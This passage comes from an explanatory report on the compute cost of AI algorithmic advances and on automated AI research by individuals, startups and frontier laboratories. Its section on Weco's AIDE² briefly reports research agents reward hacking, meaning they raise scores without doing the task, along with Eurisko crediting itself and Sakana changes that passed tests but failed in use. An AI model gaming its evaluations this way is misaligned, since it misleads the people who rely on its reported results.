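| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words ahead) | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 years | $800,000 |

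An individual could pay for the first four, and the Transformer is the most important method on the list.

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computation to develop. Most of them make the same arithmetic run faster or spread it over more chips, so a short test can show that they work. For example, ZeRO saves memory by not storing a full copy of the data structures used to train a model on every chip. Its inventors used hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s. Renting that many today would cost about $150 an hour, if a provider would rent out 50 linked chips for such a short time.

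Barnett calculated that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods. So would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI trained for about $43,000 in 2019. He concluded that restricting compute would not by itself dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

Barnett could find the hardware capacity for only 23 methods, and 13 or 14 of those fall within the limit of eight H100s, depending on how one rounds a borderline case. This result overstates what individuals could have done, because the methods with no hardware figure include nine of the eleven that used the most operations. A patient programmer might still have developed some of them on eight chips, but multi-token prediction would have taken four years.

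### The cost by 2028

The number of operations used for a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that used almost none. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the operations nearly doubled each year.

If these trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will need 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. At Karpathy's price, the rent would be:

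| Rental period | Eight H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $24 | $3,000 |
| 30 days | $17,500 | $2.2 million |
| One year | $213,000 | $27 million |

The larger cluster would finish 10^24 operations in about a month, and the smaller one in about ten years. The $2.2 million is trivial for a frontier laboratory. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.2 million every half hour.

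But a lone programmer doesn't have to invent a typical method, and cheap inventions were still appearing in 2024, though they were a shrinking share of the total. Seven of Barnett's eight methods from that year took more than 6 × 10^22 operations, which would cost at least $125,000. The eighth keeps the specialised parts of a model equally busy without distorting what the model learns. DeepSeek's researchers tested it with less than 3 × 10^21 operations, which would take eight H100s ten days and cost under $6,000.

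### What the figures leave out

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers usually also try many ideas that fail, so the real cost was higher, perhaps much higher. This matters less for the cheapest methods. Even if the Transformer's inventors had used a hundred times as much compute on failures, the project would cost only about $8,000 today. The same assumption would raise the cost of the Chinchilla work to $22 million.

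The figures also leave out much of the later work of testing whether a method still helps in a large model. Somebody has to pay for those tests before a company will risk an expensive training run on the method. An individual who publishes an idea can leave the tests to others, as the Lisbon student did, but one who keeps it secret has to pay for them unless the idea works fully at small scale.

Barnett's total also leaves out earlier research, including the years of other people's experiments that the Transformer built on. This omission is less serious than it looks for someone hoping to make the next discovery, because published results are free to read. It would be more serious if companies kept the most useful results to themselves.

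Methods that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret do not appear. The companies often work at the largest scale, so these methods may well have needed more compute than the published ones, but outsiders can't check.

Other features of the data make invention seem to need more compute than it does. Most of the inventors had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for different kinds of methods. He also left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. At the time, post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining.

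DeepSeek had to work with limited hardware because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scarcity seems to have encouraged efficient methods. But at $3 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would still cost more than $8 million, and the company's most useful methods work best in large models.

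### Small teams with large employers

Nine of the 36 papers have three authors or fewer. Noam Shazeer of Google is the only author of the paper on SwiGLU, a small change to the Transformer's internal arithmetic that Llama 3 uses. Two researchers at a British university introduced RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, and two in Germany introduced AdamW, a widely used training procedure. The Transformer paper has eight authors and the Chinchilla paper has 22.

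These teams are small by the standards of a frontier laboratory, but nearly all of them worked for a large employer. Barnett classifies 29 of the methods as coming from industry, seven from universities and none from people working independently. The industry share is probably somewhat inflated, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods he listed for DeepSeek-V3.

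University teams sometimes use a lot of computing power. Three researchers at an American university introduced context parallelism, which splits a very long text across many chips. Their hardware had the capacity of about 400 H100s.

An earlier study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), also found that a few companies, Google, OpenAI and Meta, were behind most of the important methods. It covered work up to mid-2023 and recorded which inventions were used in the ten largest language models whose developers had published enough detail. Google's inventions, not counting DeepMind's, were adopted the most, about three times as often as OpenAI's.

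The fact that the inventors worked for large companies doesn't prove that they needed to. At today's prices, Shazeer could have paid for the experiments behind SwiGLU himself, since repeating them would cost about $1,200. Companies may have dominated because they hired most of the people able to do the work. But those people also had colleagues who had tried similar ideas and knew which ones had failed, and the cost of renting computers doesn't include that knowledge.

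### Gains that grow with the size of the model

A count of methods gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured the combined effect of new methods by comparing hundreds of language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold. They also tested whether new methods helped larger models more, and judged this effect negligible.

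Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular methods. Most methods reduced the compute needed by less than half. Combining them helped less than expected because several partly solved the same problem. Together, the methods tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain at small scale, and the team estimated that untested methods added less than another 10-fold.

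They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design that language researchers commonly used before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target, 29 times as much for a harder one, and an estimated 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody improves the design.

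By extrapolating to the models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold, less than the 6,930-fold that Tadepalli's model of research took from their work. The total breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and training text correctly | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | about 2.6-fold |

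The largest models trained had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so these figures depend on extrapolating to far larger models. If the figures are roughly right, one invention that needed little computing power to develop produced most of the gain, but mainly for developers who could afford large training runs.

The second invention in the table was much harder to make on a small budget. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The rule recommended too little text, an error that later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. At the scale Kaplan's team tested, the correct rule brought almost no benefit, so a programmer with one machine would probably not have noticed the mistake. The Chinchilla team found it in 2022 by training many models, some very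 large. Byrnes suspects that nobody found it earlier because the experiments were expensive and the mistake mattered little until models became huge.

Even on tiny models, the Transformer was several times as efficient as the older design, so a lone programmer could have noticed the improvement. An idea that improved efficiency by 5% on small models and 100-fold only in a data centre would be much easier to miss.

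Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that a large laboratory needs less skill to recognise such an idea. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built version tested on a large cluster would clearly beat the LSTM, though it might be 100 times as efficient instead of 1,000. Someone with a small budget, however, has to build the new method well and compare it with an old method that other people have spent years tuning.

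Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much some gains depend on scale. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, with a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. These studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

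This dependence on scale probably matters less to a company trying to run an intelligence explosion on its existing chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Their training runs grow only modestly in that time, so growth in compute adds little to the measured gain. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. A laboratory already training at the larger scale would get the 4-fold gain straight away, while a programmer copying the method at the smaller scale would save about 9% of the compute.

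### Byrnes's reading of the same history

Byrnes relied heavily on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. He thinks the Transformer was a huge advance, but that all later improvements to the core learning method have probably added less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks this supports his forecast of a sudden jump, because once people have the right kind of algorithm, they soon approach the best efficiency it allows, so a small team would not need thousands of further inventions to make it work well.

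Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that much of this improvement is engineering needed to stop efficiency from falling as clusters grow. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity for useful work. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the share falls to 40%. When engineers bring it back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is no more efficient than it was before it bought the chips.

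Karpathy spent $73 training a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. A well-funded laboratory had spent $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown in which cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and better training data 8-fold. Anyone can now repeat the laboratory's result, but the saving came mostly from chips, data and methods that other people had produced.

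Byrnes says that he has no experience training language models, and does not consider the comparison strong evidence about a future kind of AI. The comparison supports his suggestion that there may be few important ideas. It gives much less support to his expectation that one gaming card would be enough, because the Transformer needed enormous training runs to do what today's models do.

### Gains since 2024

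The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. More recently, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capability in recent years. He also wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Renting H100s for 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million. That is less than outsiders had assumed, but almost no individual could pay it.

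Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, does not capture it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

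| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher. Barnett's list leaves out the methods that made the difference, so we can't tell from it whether they took little computing power to invent.

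Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a laboratory can owe most of its progress to algorithms and still depend on chips to test them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI systems to take over more of the search for algorithms. He thinks progress could then accelerate even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic now recommends that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The lower threshold is still 250,000 times the compute that the Transformer's inventors reported.

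Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, because Forethought points out that it needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten produces about 100 successes to learn from, while one that solves one in 100,000 will probably produce none. A programmer who trained a tiny model from scratch would have a model like the second. The programmer could avoid this problem by downloading a capable open-weight model, and could then test new post-training methods without paying for pretraining.

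## Experiments in automated AI research on small budgets

A programmer who downloads or rents a capable model can also use it to do research. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, gave an AI agent a small training program and let it experiment without him. Several companies much smaller than a frontier laboratory have built more elaborate systems of this kind.

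### Karpathy's loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published about 630 lines of training code that run on a single GPU. One file prepares the training text and measures the results, and the agent has to leave it alone. Another contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in a third. The agent then repeats four steps:

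1. It reads the code and the earlier results and chooses a change, such as adding a layer to the model.
2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes.
3. It checks how well the trained model predicts text that was not in the training data.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour. In one overnight run described by VentureBeat, it completed 126 experiments and lowered the score by about 3%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

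Karpathy then let an agent work for two days on a 12-layer model from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), his kit for training small language models. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a 24-layer model, which cut the time eight H100s needed to train it to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

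The two-day run probably used more than one GPU. One GPU can finish at most 576 five-minute tests in that time, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* credits the result to a private version of autoresearch. At $3 per chip-hour, renting eight H100s for two days would have cost about $1,150 plus the agent's fees, which one person could still afford.

Less than a week earlier, a human contributor had found a larger improvement by suggesting a different collection of training text, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. Karpathy had tried several other collections without success. The public version of autoresearch could not have found this improvement because it doesn't let the agent change the data.

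One user worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the test. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps whatever lowers the score will keep some that were lucky or that suit only the text used for scoring. The larger model provides a partial check, because Karpathy judged it on separate reasoning and knowledge tests, where it needed at least 0.2565 to match GPT-2. Seven runs of the previous version averaged 0.2571, with three below 0.2565, while five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

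Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, tried autoresearch overnight on a model that used his company's internal data. He reported 37 experiments and a 19% gain in performance. His figure can't be compared directly with Karpathy's 11%, which is a saving in training time. Another user ran the program on a Mac Mini, where 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed.

### Is it just automated tuning?

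Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. AutoML also runs a long series of experiments to choose a model's data, design and settings. According to Kahn, it usually picks the next change at random or with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the best designs found so far. An AI agent, by contrast, can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try.

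Karpathy replied to critics that neural architecture search, the AutoML method for designing networks, was "totally useless by comparison". A language model can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet. The critics are right that the loop of making and testing changes is old, but using a language model to choose the changes is new, as Karpathy argued. Even so, only about one in 35 of the agent's changes helped.

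It is also hard to tell how much an agent discovers for itself. VentureBeat reports that a network of 35 agents arrived within 17 hours at several methods, including RMSNorm, that human researchers had taken nearly eight years to develop. But RMSNorm has been public since 2019, so it was very likely in the training data of the models behind the agents. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives this as a reason such contributions are hard to interpret.

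### Why this is not recursive self-improvement

The agent in autoresearch improves a different and much weaker model. Karpathy suggests using Claude or OpenAI's Codex as the agent. He says talking to a model of GPT-2's ability is like talking to a kindergartener. Training such a model takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, while a current Claude model may take over a million times as many. The small model can't take over the research, and apart from its notes, the agent is no better at research after 700 experiments than at the start.

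The agent is also the product of a frontier laboratory. Karpathy supplied the code, the instructions and the idea of connecting them to the agent, but its ability to read the code and suggest improvements came from a training run he could not have paid for.

Karpathy expected every frontier laboratory to adopt the method. He described many agents tuning small models together, with the laboratory testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admitted that this is much more complicated with a laboratory's code than with 630 lines of code, but called it "just engineering". The laboratories have more to gain. An 11% saving is worth about $5 on a $48 training run and, if the same changes work at that size, $22 million on a $200 million one.

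### What 11% a round would add up to

Suppose that every two-day round cut the remaining training time by the same 11%:

| Rounds | Days | Time to match GPT-2 | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 hours | 1.1-fold |
| 6 | 12 | 1 hour | 2-fold |
| 20 | 40 | 12 minutes | 10-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 0.07 seconds | 100,000-fold |

If the gains continued at the same rate, the programmer's methods would make up for a laboratory's 100,000-fold advantage in chips in less than seven months, as long as the laboratory didn't copy them. But eight chips would then have to train a language model in 0.07 seconds, which is hardly possible, so the gains would have to shrink long before that. Even steady gains would not amount to an intelligence explosion, because the agent itself would not be improving.

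Karpathy's next round yielded less, reducing the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, or about 8%, according to the software company Apidog. If every later gain were three quarters as large as the one before, the total speed-up would never exceed about 1.6-fold, but two rounds are far too few to establish such a trend.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The average record was only about 4.5% faster than the one before, but these gains compounded to cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

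Most of those gains came from techniques developed outside the contest. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques that contributors imported from papers or software libraries, 3-fold to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6-fold to ideas they invented for the contest. A programmer working in secret could still import published techniques but would miss the ideas that other contributors shared.

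One of the invented ideas was Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, later adopted it. A cheap experiment thus produced an idea that large companies use, but people came up with it, not an AI. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged the ideas behind them to be shallow or moderate in depth. It also noted that the ideas behind many recent human records were no deeper, and that four cases are too few to show a difference.

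More computing power helped the agents only a little. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code and Codex worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $42,000 at $3 an hour. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 taken by the best human entry.

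The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could beat the starting point. Both needed new human records to keep improving, and people intervened about 100 times. Claude Code kept declaring the work finished and waiting for instructions, while Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Prime Intellect calls the experiment a lower bound on what agents can do, because the set-up was rough.

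Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in 153 runs, some lasting eight days on eight H200 GPUs. The company says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that methods from such contests work in larger models.

A fixed test can also hold back an agent that rewrites itself. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once the agent has learned everything the test can measure. For example, if an agent already solves every problem on a programming test, no change to its code can raise its score, even one that would help it solve harder problems. The Cambridge researchers and their partners have proposed a way to avoid this limit.

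### Sakana AI and Weco

Small companies have come closer to recursive self-improvement than Karpathy did. In 2025, Sakana AI in Tokyo and researchers at the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, so the program that makes the improvements also benefits from them. Its score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose by 30 percentage points, more than doubling.

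The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the scaffold around a language model but leaves the model unchanged. Ord expects this kind of self-improvement loop to run out of improvements fairly soon.

Sakana AI is trying to replace much of the computing power used in AI research with better ideas. Its ShinkaEvolve system, which improves programs by repeatedly altering them, solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 attempts. It also found a new way to share work among the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model. The company believes recursive self-improvement is possible with modest computing power, which would let countries without huge data centres take part.

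Sakana AI wants its advances to build on one another with "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". This approach is more helpful to a medium-sized country than to a lone programmer, because a national budget is still far larger than an individual's. Sakana's ALE-Agent also used a lot of computing power when it came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. The company partly credits the win to "massive inference-time scaling", which means using more computation while the agent works on a problem.

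Weco, a start-up that raised $8 million in early funding according to AI Engineer, makes AIDE², a system that puts one research loop inside another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an inner agent that tries to improve code for a range of AI research tasks, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent. The outer agent keeps a new version only if it does better on data that the inner agent never sees. In one eight-day run, AIDE² made seven successive improvements without human help.

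The improvements also helped on four tests not used in the search, according to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of influential papers. Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task properly, fell from 55% to 32%. That is still common enough to mislead a programmer who doesn't check the results, as Lenat found when one of Eurisko's rules assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Sakana AI has seen similar shortcuts, as well as changes that passed tests but failed in practical use.

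Seven improvements in eight days are not enough to show an intelligence explosion. The survey describes it as an open question whether such gains keep compounding outside limited tests. AIDE², like the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes only the code around a model, and its outer loop runs on Claude, according to Noqta.

### Recursive's first results

Recursive is much richer. Researchers from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta founded it to build AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion before it had published any technical results.

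Its first results came in June 2026. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, writes the code, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before it accepts an improvement, it checks for reward hacking and for differences due to chance. Recursive tested it on three tasks:

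| Task | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model for five minutes on one GPU (lower score is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 pieces of GPU code (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On the first task, Karpathy's, Recursive's system beat the best solution that dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had found by working together. Their solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as the system's to match the score of Karpathy's overnight run. In the speedrun, which people had been improving for two years, the system cut the time by less than 3%. On the GPU code, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit.

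Recursive also started the system from a plain Transformer with a score of 1.059. The system reached 0.9344, slightly better than the public group's best. This suggests that a small project doesn't need to start from a well-tuned program, although Recursive notes that the underlying models may already have known many of the techniques.

A five-minute test on one H100 costs about 25 cents, so a lone programmer can afford thousands of them. Recursive chose these tasks partly because they give quick, clear results, but its longer-term plans need far more hardware. According to Amazon, Recursive signed a $410 million agreement with its cloud business in July 2026. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said the partnership would supply the infrastructure to automate research "at scale". At $3 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 137 million chip-hours, nearly 10,000 times what Prime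 Intellect used. If Recursive sets off an intelligence explosion, it may have few employees compared with a frontier laboratory, but it will have spent far more than a lone programmer could afford.

### How much a lone programmer can borrow

Each of these loops needs a capable model to run the experiments. A lone programmer can download an open-weight model, which nobody can take away, or rent a better one from a frontier laboratory.

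The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, which the public can use but not download. The language-model researcher Sebastian Raschka compares each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives his results for December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

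How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, but the lag then grew because no better open-weight model followed. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its general index. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

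Test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, probably does better on tests than in practical use. His median guess was that it was six months behind the best closed models. These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories use only internally.

If a laboratory's systems doubled in research ability every month during an intelligence explosion, a programmer who got each model three months late would always have models with an eighth of the research ability of the laboratory's latest ones, and far fewer copies of them.

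A programmer may also be free to download a model but unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Just holding it in memory would take 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, at about $1,440 a day. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for running it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fitted on one GPU scored 40, about 23 points below the best model overall. A programmer who uses only one GPU is therefore much more than three months behind.

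Renting is cheaper. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that completing one task in a set of AI tests in July 2026 cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable. If choosing and coding one experiment costs as much as one task, 700 experiments would cost $28 with DeepSeek, $665 with Kimi K3 or $1,925 with Fable. Almost any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so a programmer who loses access through one can switch to another.

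A programmer who rents a closed model depends on its owner's permission. In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards that would quietly make its Fable 5 model less effective at some kinds of AI research, citing concerns about recursive self-improvement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reversed the policy after researchers protested. A laboratory could impose similar limits if it thought a customer was close to starting an intelligence explosion. It could also learn what the customer was doing from their requests.

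Open-weight models avoid those limits but still depend partly on the closed ones. Mowshowitz argues that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. He doesn't think this explains most of the model's ability. But if frontier laboratories stopped offering their best models to the public, open-weight developers would lose that source of training data, and the programmers who download their models could fall further behind.

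## What is observed at large AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories also use their own models for research, including stronger ones they have not released. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of how much of that research AI does. AI systems do a large and growing share of the work, while people still decide most of its direction. Most of the figures come from the companies.

### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

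In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study:

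| Kind of work | Share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The agents did best at watching a training run that someone else had set up. They did much worse at building the systems that train, test and run models, and a project without human engineers would need agents that could do both.

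The 23% and 46% figures may not be comparable, because researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. It found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

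Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI shows far less ability in records of real work than on benchmarks. On METR's benchmark, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. Six months later, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which are less common in real research.

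People also supplied most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. According to iXBT, post-training and safety staff said all of them came from people. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. A large laboratory therefore has no monopoly on ideas yet, though it may gain an advantage if good ideas start to come from whoever runs the most agents.

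### What the agents cost

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, roughly ten times what a typical full-time American worker earns. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. These figures cover only running the agents, not the chips needed for experiments.

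OpenAI probably pays less than list price to run its own models, but an outside programmer has to pay the full price. A programmer with $10,000 a year to spend could buy $40 of AI per working day, a sixtieth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses. If OpenAI's agents cost about as much per task as Claude Fable, then for less than $9,000 a year the programmer could use DeepSeek's open-weight model to attempt about as many tasks as that researcher's agents do, though the model is weaker.

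A lone programmer would find it harder to keep up as usage grew. The median OpenAI researcher's usage was just over $600 a day in mid-August and $1,500 in September, and a programmer who matched it in August would have needed almost four times the budget by October. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

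OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The implied gain is smaller if the last few people on a team add less than the first few.

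These answers are opinions, but they also suggest that chips are scarcer than people, since OpenAI's researchers would give up a smaller share of their chips than of their colleagues. A lone programmer with cheap agents would still be short of chips.

### Anthropic's own measurements

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

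More code also means more work for reviewers, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this kind of limit. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its original time. The whole job is then only 1.85 times as fast, and even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

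Anthropic runs a more controlled test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Because the task stays the same, the test allows comparisons between models and with people. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't measure how much faster a real training run would be.

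In another experiment, Anthropic's agents did safety research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant performing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, a sum many individuals could raise. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, a weakness that a programmer without a large model would not have discovered.

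Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had scored 51%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test therefore measures progress between models and does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

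### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

These all measure work done, but an intelligence explosion requires better models. METR, which took no payment, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

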